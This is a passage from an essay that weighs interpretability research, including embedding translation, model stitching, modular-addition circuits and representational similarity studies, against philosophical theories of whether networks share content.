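The last row has the highest scores, but it is not evidence for vec2vec, because Stella, GTE and E5 all build on BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings are compatible without translation. Between models built on different base models, vec2vec ranked the right text first in 82 to 100 per cent of cases.

Cosine similarity can also be misleading here. A rival matching method also reached 0.83 for GTR to E5, with the advantage of receiving embeddings of the same texts from both models, but it almost never identified the right text. Its output pointed in roughly the right direction for any passage but didn't distinguish between passages.

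The translated embeddings also preserved some information about the original text. Jha and colleagues fed translated embeddings of 50 company emails to a program that reconstructs text from embeddings. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that up to 80 per cent of the reconstructions revealed something about the original emails. For example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval produced a sentence about an "upcoming expense statement". The standard was low, since revealing any information counted as success.

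vec2vec did much worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, translators trained on the Wikipedia passages ranked the right text first in only 1 to 60 per cent of cases between models with different foundations. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text, ranged from almost no success to 72 per cent. When Jha and colleagues used translated captions to search 5,000 pictures, the right picture was among the top 16 for 23 per cent of captions. CLIP's own caption embeddings managed 75 per cent, and guessing would give 0.3 per cent.

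Training was also unreliable. With related models, 14 of 15 runs from different random starts reached 80 per cent accuracy within a fixed training time, but with unrelated models only 3 of 15 did. For their main results, Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Measuring accuracy requires some known pairs, so someone without any would have to choose a run by another measure, such as how well it met the training requirements.

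### Whether there is only one way to fit two spaces together

Churchland suggested in 1998 that two similar structures would generally fit together in only one way, so they could be matched without knowing beforehand which points correspond. vec2vec is a much harder test of this than three concepts in a triangle, or the eight categories that Raizada and Connolly matched across brains. In successful runs, it correctly matches most of the thousands of new texts it is tested on, despite being trained without any matched pairs. A state's position relative to others can therefore identify it in considerable detail across separately trained models.

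The failed runs may have stopped before finding a good fit, so they don't refute Churchland. A counterexample would be a translator that meets all four requirements as well as a successful translator does but pairs the texts wrongly. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether any failed run produced one.

The two models did have a looser common reference, because both sets of passages came from the same collection and so covered the same topics in about the same proportions. If one passage in twenty is about football, a region with a twentieth of the points is a candidate for football in both spaces. Churchland could accept this help, but people have different histories, as Calvo Garzon's dog breeder and beginner do. A test closer to the human case would train vec2vec on one model's embeddings of recipes and the other's embeddings of court judgments.

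The number of ways to fit two spaces together also depends on what the translator may do to them. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) split a network that recognises handwritten digits and rejoined the two parts with a trained linear map. They trained the map on labels shifted by one, so that a picture of 0 had to produce the answer "1". This worked, especially at later layers, and other shifts worked too. The network therefore fits onto itself in several ways if all that matters is which category each state ends up in.

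The reason is mostly geometrical. By a late layer, the states form about ten tight clusters, one per digit. A linear map can send ten cluster centres to any ten others if the original centres are linearly independent, which requires a layer of at least ten units. Such a map then exists for each of the 3,628,800 ways to pair the clusters. A rotation has to preserve distances, so it would allow far fewer pairings, usually only one.

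Churchland's claim is therefore plausible for translators that have to preserve the relations among many different states, but false for linear maps between a few clusters. vec2vec's adapters are nonlinear, so they have more freedom than a linear map, and only the training requirements restrict it. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations instead. Even a unique fit would not answer Calvo Garzon's objection, because his rival translations describe the same states in different words.

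### One adapter pair per model

vec2vec needs a new translator for each pair of models. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect many language models through a single shared space, using states from their middle layers. Each model has a linear encoder into the shared space and a linear decoder out of it, and all the models use the same two small networks around that space. To translate from Llama to Qwen, one combines Llama's encoder with Qwen's decoder.

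Unlike vec2vec, this method learns from matched examples. Every model receives the same stretches of text, and training brings the states for the same text together and pushes those for different texts apart. The decoders also learn to reconstruct each model's states, both from its own encoding and from the encodings of the others. Kim and colleagues trained the system on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They then froze it and added OLMo-2-7B by training only OLMo's encoder and decoder.

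On new text of the kinds used in training, the nearest of 3,600 candidate states from another model came from the same text as the original state at least 99.6 per cent of the time. On nine quite different collections, the figure was 61 to 79 per cent, partly because these collections contained many similar texts.

However, Kim and colleagues had selected the models for compatibility. They first fitted a linear map between Llama and each of nine candidates, and tested whether it could find the matching text among 4,096. It succeeded at least 98.6 per cent of the time for four candidates and at most 4.7 per cent for the other five, which they left out. The rejected models included Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. These results are evidence that a linear map can't create a match between just any two models, but they also mean that the high scores describe models already known to match. Two models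 may still have features in common when a linear map between them fails, since SharedSAE found shared dictionary entries in a group that included a Gemma model.

Kim and colleagues also trained one sparse autoencoder on the shared space, with a dictionary of 32,768 entries of which 32 are active at a time. They measured how far two models activate the same entries for the same text by dividing the number of entries active in both by the number active in either:

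overlap = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

Here S₁ and S₂ are the two sets of active entries. The average overlap was 0.59 to 0.61 for pairs of the four original models, meaning that the two sets shared about 24 of their 32 entries. It was 0.60 to 0.61 for pairs that included OLMo, whose states were not used to train the dictionary. Two random sets of entries would overlap by about 0.001.

This is weaker evidence of shared features than the comparison with chance suggests. Training had already pushed the models' states for the same text together, and almost any dictionary will activate similar entries for two nearly identical states. This applies to OLMo too, because its encoder had learned to place each text at the average of the other four models' positions. A dictionary with random weights would be a better baseline. If it also produced an overlap near 0.6, the figure would reflect the alignment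 of the states and would not be further evidence of which features the models have.

### Running one model's states in another

Kim and colleagues also tested whether one model can continue from another's state. They gave both models the same text, translated the first model's state at the last token, and put the translated state in the middle of the second model, whose upper layers then predicted the next token. Across different models, this prediction matched the second model's normal one in 72 to 88 per cent of cases. The two models' normal predictions matched 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points less often.

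The upper layers can evidently use the translated state, but it isn't their only source of information. The second model kept its own states for all the earlier tokens, and these already contained most of the text. Inserting a translated state from an unrelated text would show how much the right one contributes.

One of their examples shows how much the receiving model can matter. They gave the models a sentence to complete about which AI model "I" am. Qwen normally completed it with its own name, while Llama completed it with a denial that it was an AI model. When Qwen's upper layers continued from Llama's translated state, the answer was again Qwen. This needn't be a failure of translation, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and a state that amounts to "my name comes next" would properly lead to a different name in each model.

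In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested translation without showing the second model the original question. A small trained network translated the first model's state for a question, such as how many wheels a bicycle has. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated state into a second model that had received only the prompt "Answer:", and let it write up to 25 tokens. The test counted as a success if the second model's state for this new text was closer to its state for the original question than to its states for 19 other questions. As a control, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated state for a different question.

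The translations were fairly good. For three pairs of models, they identified the right state in the second model from among 20 candidates 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance and 5 to 15 per cent for translators with untrained weights. Translation into FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes a text in both directions at once, did no better than chance.

But insertion worked for only one of the three successful pairs. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the written text matched the right question in 7 of 30 trials, and in none with the control. After correction for testing three pairs, the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The 30 trials covered only ten questions, each repeated three times. Insertion never worked for the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the second model, although Mistral's states had been as easy to pick out as Phi's. Finding the right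 state in another model therefore doesn't guarantee that the other model can use it.

Even the successful trials usually didn't produce an answer. The bicycle question led to text about the number of legs on animals, and a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred the vehicle of a representation (the activation pattern that carries it) but not its meaning. A defender of content similarity could reply that the experiment transferred some content, because counting an animal's legs has something in common with counting a bicycle's wheels. It is hard to conclude more from so few successes.

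### What the translator itself contributes

The success of a translation may depend more on the map between the models than on the models themselves. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that they could stitch a late layer of one image network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. This made them suspicious, because the second network was repeating several stages of processing that the states had already been through. They suggested that the map was producing states different from those the second network normally receives, but that led to the same answers.

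Smith and colleagues demonstrated this possibility by replacing the first network with clusters of random numbers. They gave each cluster the label of an ImageNet category and trained a map from the clusters into a network that classifies photographs. At the later layers, the photograph network labelled every cluster correctly, although none of the numbers came from a photograph. In another test, they joined the first layers of a photograph network to the last layers of one that recognises birds by their song. They matched each of ten kinds of picture to a bird, and the combined network got 88 per cent right at the final layer, compared with 78 per cent for the birdsong network on its own task.

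Bansal and colleagues' control with an untrained network doesn't detect this problem. An untrained network fails because it hasn't sorted its inputs into categories, whereas the random clusters are already sorted. The control shows that the map doesn't do the sorting, but it doesn't show that both networks sort by the same properties.

Testing a map on individual new texts guards against arbitrary pairings better than testing it on categories. A map can learn an arbitrary pairing of ten clusters and apply it to every new member of each cluster, but learning an arbitrary pairing of individual texts would not help it match a new text. vec2vec passes this test without training on any pairs, and Kim and colleagues' linear adapters pass it after training on matched texts.

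Another possibility with matched texts is that an adapter matches them partly by their words alone. As with SharedSAE, one could check this by connecting a model with random weights to the shared space. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) similarly recommends using a randomly initialised network in stitching to estimate how much the map has learned by itself.

The choice of test inputs also matters. In another experiment by Smith and colleagues, every handwritten 0 had a red background, every 1 a green one, and so on. They stitched a network that had learned only the colours to one that had learned only the shapes, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. Since colour and shape always went together, no picture could show that the two networks relied on different things.

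*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes such failures to ignoring each network's invariances, the changes to an input that make no difference to it. The colour network responds the same way to a red 3 and a red 7, and the shape network to a red 3 and a green 3. Testing on such pictures would distinguish the two networks, just as ordinary photographs revealed the network that had learned to detect a single pixel. The study also proposes training the map to reproduce the second network's activity in all the layers after the join, because matching only its answers is too lenient and matching only its states at the join can be too strict.

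## Networks that give the same answers by different internal means

Some networks, unlike Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks, agree on every possible input. They may still compute their answers differently, and to find out, researchers have to work out the steps of the computation. This is easiest in small networks that perform a mathematical task.

### Adding on a clock face

One such task is modular addition, in which the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, and 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers with a modulus of 59.

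Many of these networks learned to place the numbers around a circle in their first layer. With a modulus of p, the number a has the coordinates

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. It sets how far around the circle one moves from each number to the next. At a frequency of 1, the numbers are in their usual order, as on a clock face.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that adds by rotation. On a 12-hour face, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network has coordinates instead of angles, so it uses the formulas

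cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Here 10 has the coordinates (0.50, −0.87) and 3 has (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.50), the position of 1, and the network gives its highest score to the number in that direction. Zhong and colleagues call this method the clock.

The clock requires the network to multiply coordinates. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that every part counted equally, their networks learned another method, called the pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3 this is (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the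 centre, so the network has to find which line the midpoint is on, much like finding a slice of pizza. This requires only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute.

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: angle of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 30° | 195° (same line as 15°) | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | none | 0 |
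| 2 + 8 = 10 | 300° | none | 0 |

The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because all such pairs have the centre as their midpoint. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar trouble. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A pizza network that kept only one of its circles got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, while a clock network with three circles got all of them right.

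Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell clock networks from pizza networks. The first compared the effects of small changes to each of the two inputs, which should be the same in a pizza network because only the midpoint matters. The similarity was 99 per cent in a typical pizza network and 33 per cent in a typical clock network. The second test measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means complete dependence, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The clock method was more common in networks with more attention, and the pizza method in those with wider layers. Only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers had circles, and the team left the other solutions for later study.

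These networks are a problem for a theory that relies on distances. A clock and a pizza network with the same frequency place the numbers identically in their first layer, so the distance correlation there is 1, although they then compute differently. Two networks could also add by the same method while their distance correlation was close to zero. This could happen if one used a circle with frequency 17 and the other a circle with frequency 3, both of which appeared in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks. The number next to 0 is 7 on the first circle and 20 on the second. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts.

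### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways to reorder five cards form another group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two operations from a group, for example to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. They concluded that the networks use matrices, which are tables of numbers that describe rotations and similar changes:

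1. Turn the operations a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined operation.
3. Multiply the result by the matrix that undoes each possible answer c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal to get the score for c.

The score is highest when c exactly undoes the combined operation. In modular addition, each matrix is a rotation and the score is 2cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of the possible answer, so the clock is a special case of this algorithm. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the answer 1 scores 2 and the answer 2 scores 1.73.

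Most groups have several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any selection of them. Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm in networks trained on seven different groups. But when they trained 50 networks on shuffles of five cards, each with a different random seed, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Most often they learned two, one of which records only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. The team called this weak universality, meaning networks share general principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Strong universality would require the same features and circuits in every network. The team still thought a periodic table of features might be possible for real tasks, with each network using only some of its entries.

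In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simple case of even and odd shuffles. In their account, the networks use cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as all those that put card 1 in fifth place. A hidden unit adds one number that depends on the first shuffle to another that depends on the second. The total is zero when the combined shuffle belongs to the unit's coset. Units for other cosets narrow down the answer until one shuffle remains.

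They tested this account by altering 128 trained networks. Under this account, reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution should prevent the two numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 0. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The units normally turn negative totals into zero, which loses information about whether a total was exactly zero. When they made the units output the absolute value instead, the networks' average error fell from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion. The matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

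The two teams disagreed even though both had complete access to small networks and knew the mathematics of the task. Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. For example, an answer's score correlates with the sum of the matrix diagonal because both rise with the number of cosets that the answer shares with the correct one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts missed much of the internal structure, and proposes one that unifies them. It tests this explanation by using it to prove how well a network must perform. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others did not fit the explanation.

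### One algorithm at different levels of description

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, pizza and coset networks all use versions of one algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one replace a sum with several smaller ones. Suppose one wants to add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock. Dividing them by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, so the answer must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Dividing them by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 5 leaves 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must too. The answer is 1, the only number from 0 to 11 that meets both conditions.

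This doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each circle narrows the answer to such a set, and several circles together single out one number. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in clock, pizza and simpler networks.

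Whether the clock and the pizza count as the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search procedure but store their lists differently. A vague enough description, such as "combine several clues about the answer", would fit almost any two networks. McCracken and colleagues' description is more specific, since it predicts how many frequencies a network needs. They also replaced the units in simpler, non-transformer networks with idealised waves without losing accuracy.

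Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock arises naturally at all. They took a clock and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined the inputs to each group. In both networks these inputs formed the same filled disc, as midpoints would, whereas the clock should have produced a bare circle. In hundreds of other networks, the units of supposed clock and pizza networks also responded most strongly to very similar pairs of numbers. Networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so the team regards the geometries as members of one family.

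This is good evidence that the networks' first computing steps are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. It doesn't fully explain their tests, which concerned the networks' outputs, because networks could share the disc but use it differently in later steps. The analysis also assumes that each unit responds to a single frequency, so it may not apply to networks without circles. For groups in general, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) offers mathematical support for the idea that training leads networks to irreducible representations.

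### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) present a starker contrast in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each of their networks draws one picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input it can receive.

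One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each drawn by a network. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor chose which ones would be the parents of the next generation. The site then randomly changed the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections. Over many generations, this produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers but random starting weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

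Because the inputs are positions, one can also draw each hidden unit's response as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular and show no symmetry until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two halves of the face separately when it could use the same computation for both, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

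Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and observed the picture. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorted the picture without changing it in any meaningful way. The contrast remained when they examined the main directions of variation and when they changed many weights together in random directions. They ran these further tests because the trained network might have equally orderly features that lie along combinations of units, as the face recogniser's did.

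The comparison is limited because the team judged order and disorder by eye and chose which weight changes to illustrate, though they published the full set. They compared only three pictures in depth. Each network learned just one picture, whereas a network trained on many skulls might have to learn that they are symmetrical. Human visitors had also selected the evolved networks over generations, probably favouring symmetry. The experiment shows that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar organisation, but it doesn't show that large models have the same disorder.

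The evidence for large models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate ways of adding. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean either that its addition was more unified or that it had learned more special cases. By contrast, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism, made of several circles, for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Gradient descent can therefore produce the kind of reuse that the trained skull network lacked.

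### Similar states and different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a gap between representation and reasoning in 16 language models from eight families. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and used CKA to compare the models' states at the last token of each problem. The main results cover 14 of the models, or 91 pairs.

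The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 for problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 for problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the harder problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they did not test this explanation independently.

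They also split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to process a problem similarly and then diverge as they prepare an answer.

The high CKA scores should be compared with a better baseline. The formula for random numbers gives a chance CKA of about 0.91 for a layer of 2,000 units on 200 inputs, and each group here had just over 200 problems. Models with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison. The neighbour overlaps are far above chance, but untrained models reached 0.592 on that measure, so much of the similarity may come from the models' shared design and the wording of the problems.

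The evidence about reasoning is also indirect. Usama and Chang measured each model's state before it had written any of its answer, so they could not compare written steps of reasoning. The late layers prepare the next token, so models with different vocabularies or answer styles could differ there even if they solved the problem in the same way.

A third experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier learned to predict from one model's states whether that model would answer correctly. Applied to another model, it was 66 per cent accurate, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9 per cent accurate. Removing this information from the models changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of their answers. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, there was little shared information to remove,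 and information about whether an answer will be right may play no part in producing it.

### Which kind of sharing content requires

Networks can share a geometry, features or an algorithm (the steps from input to answer). The adding networks show that a shared geometry in one layer doesn't guarantee a shared algorithm, and that networks with the same algorithm can have unrelated distances. Identifying the features doesn't establish the algorithm either, since Chughtai's and Stander's teams found the same regularities in similar networks but inferred different computations from them.

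A theory of content doesn't need to require that thinkers share an algorithm. One person may add 36 and 59 by carrying a ten, and another by adding 60 and taking away 1, but both are thinking about 36 and 59. If sharing content required using the same steps, people who calculated differently couldn't disagree about a sum. It would also be unclear how finely to divide the steps, as the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms shows.

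Two networks don't seem to need a shared geometry to represent the same number. Two adding networks with different frequencies place different numbers next to 7, but each has a state that occurs when the input is 7 and leads to the right sums. Churchland would have to say that these states differ in content, or look for a similarity that remains when the frequency changes. Such a similarity exists, because multiplying every number by the same amount can turn one circle into the other and keeps every true sum true. But then we can't tell from the structure alone which state stands for 7, since the same multiplication turns 7 into another number.

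Shared features come closest to what a theory of content needs, if the networks use them. A classifier can find information that plays no part in a model's answers, and Fodor and Lepore's flight example showed that the effects of a state depend on the rest of the network. Researchers therefore need to know enough about the algorithm to tell whether a feature contributes to the answer, even if the networks use it differently.

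By this standard, networks can share some contents and not others. A clock network and a pizza network would both represent the two numbers and the answer, but a true clock would also have an intermediate state for the sum. The pizza's midpoint is the same for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, so it can't represent their different sums. The two skull networks both represent which colour belongs at each position, but only the evolved one appears to have a state for the mouth.
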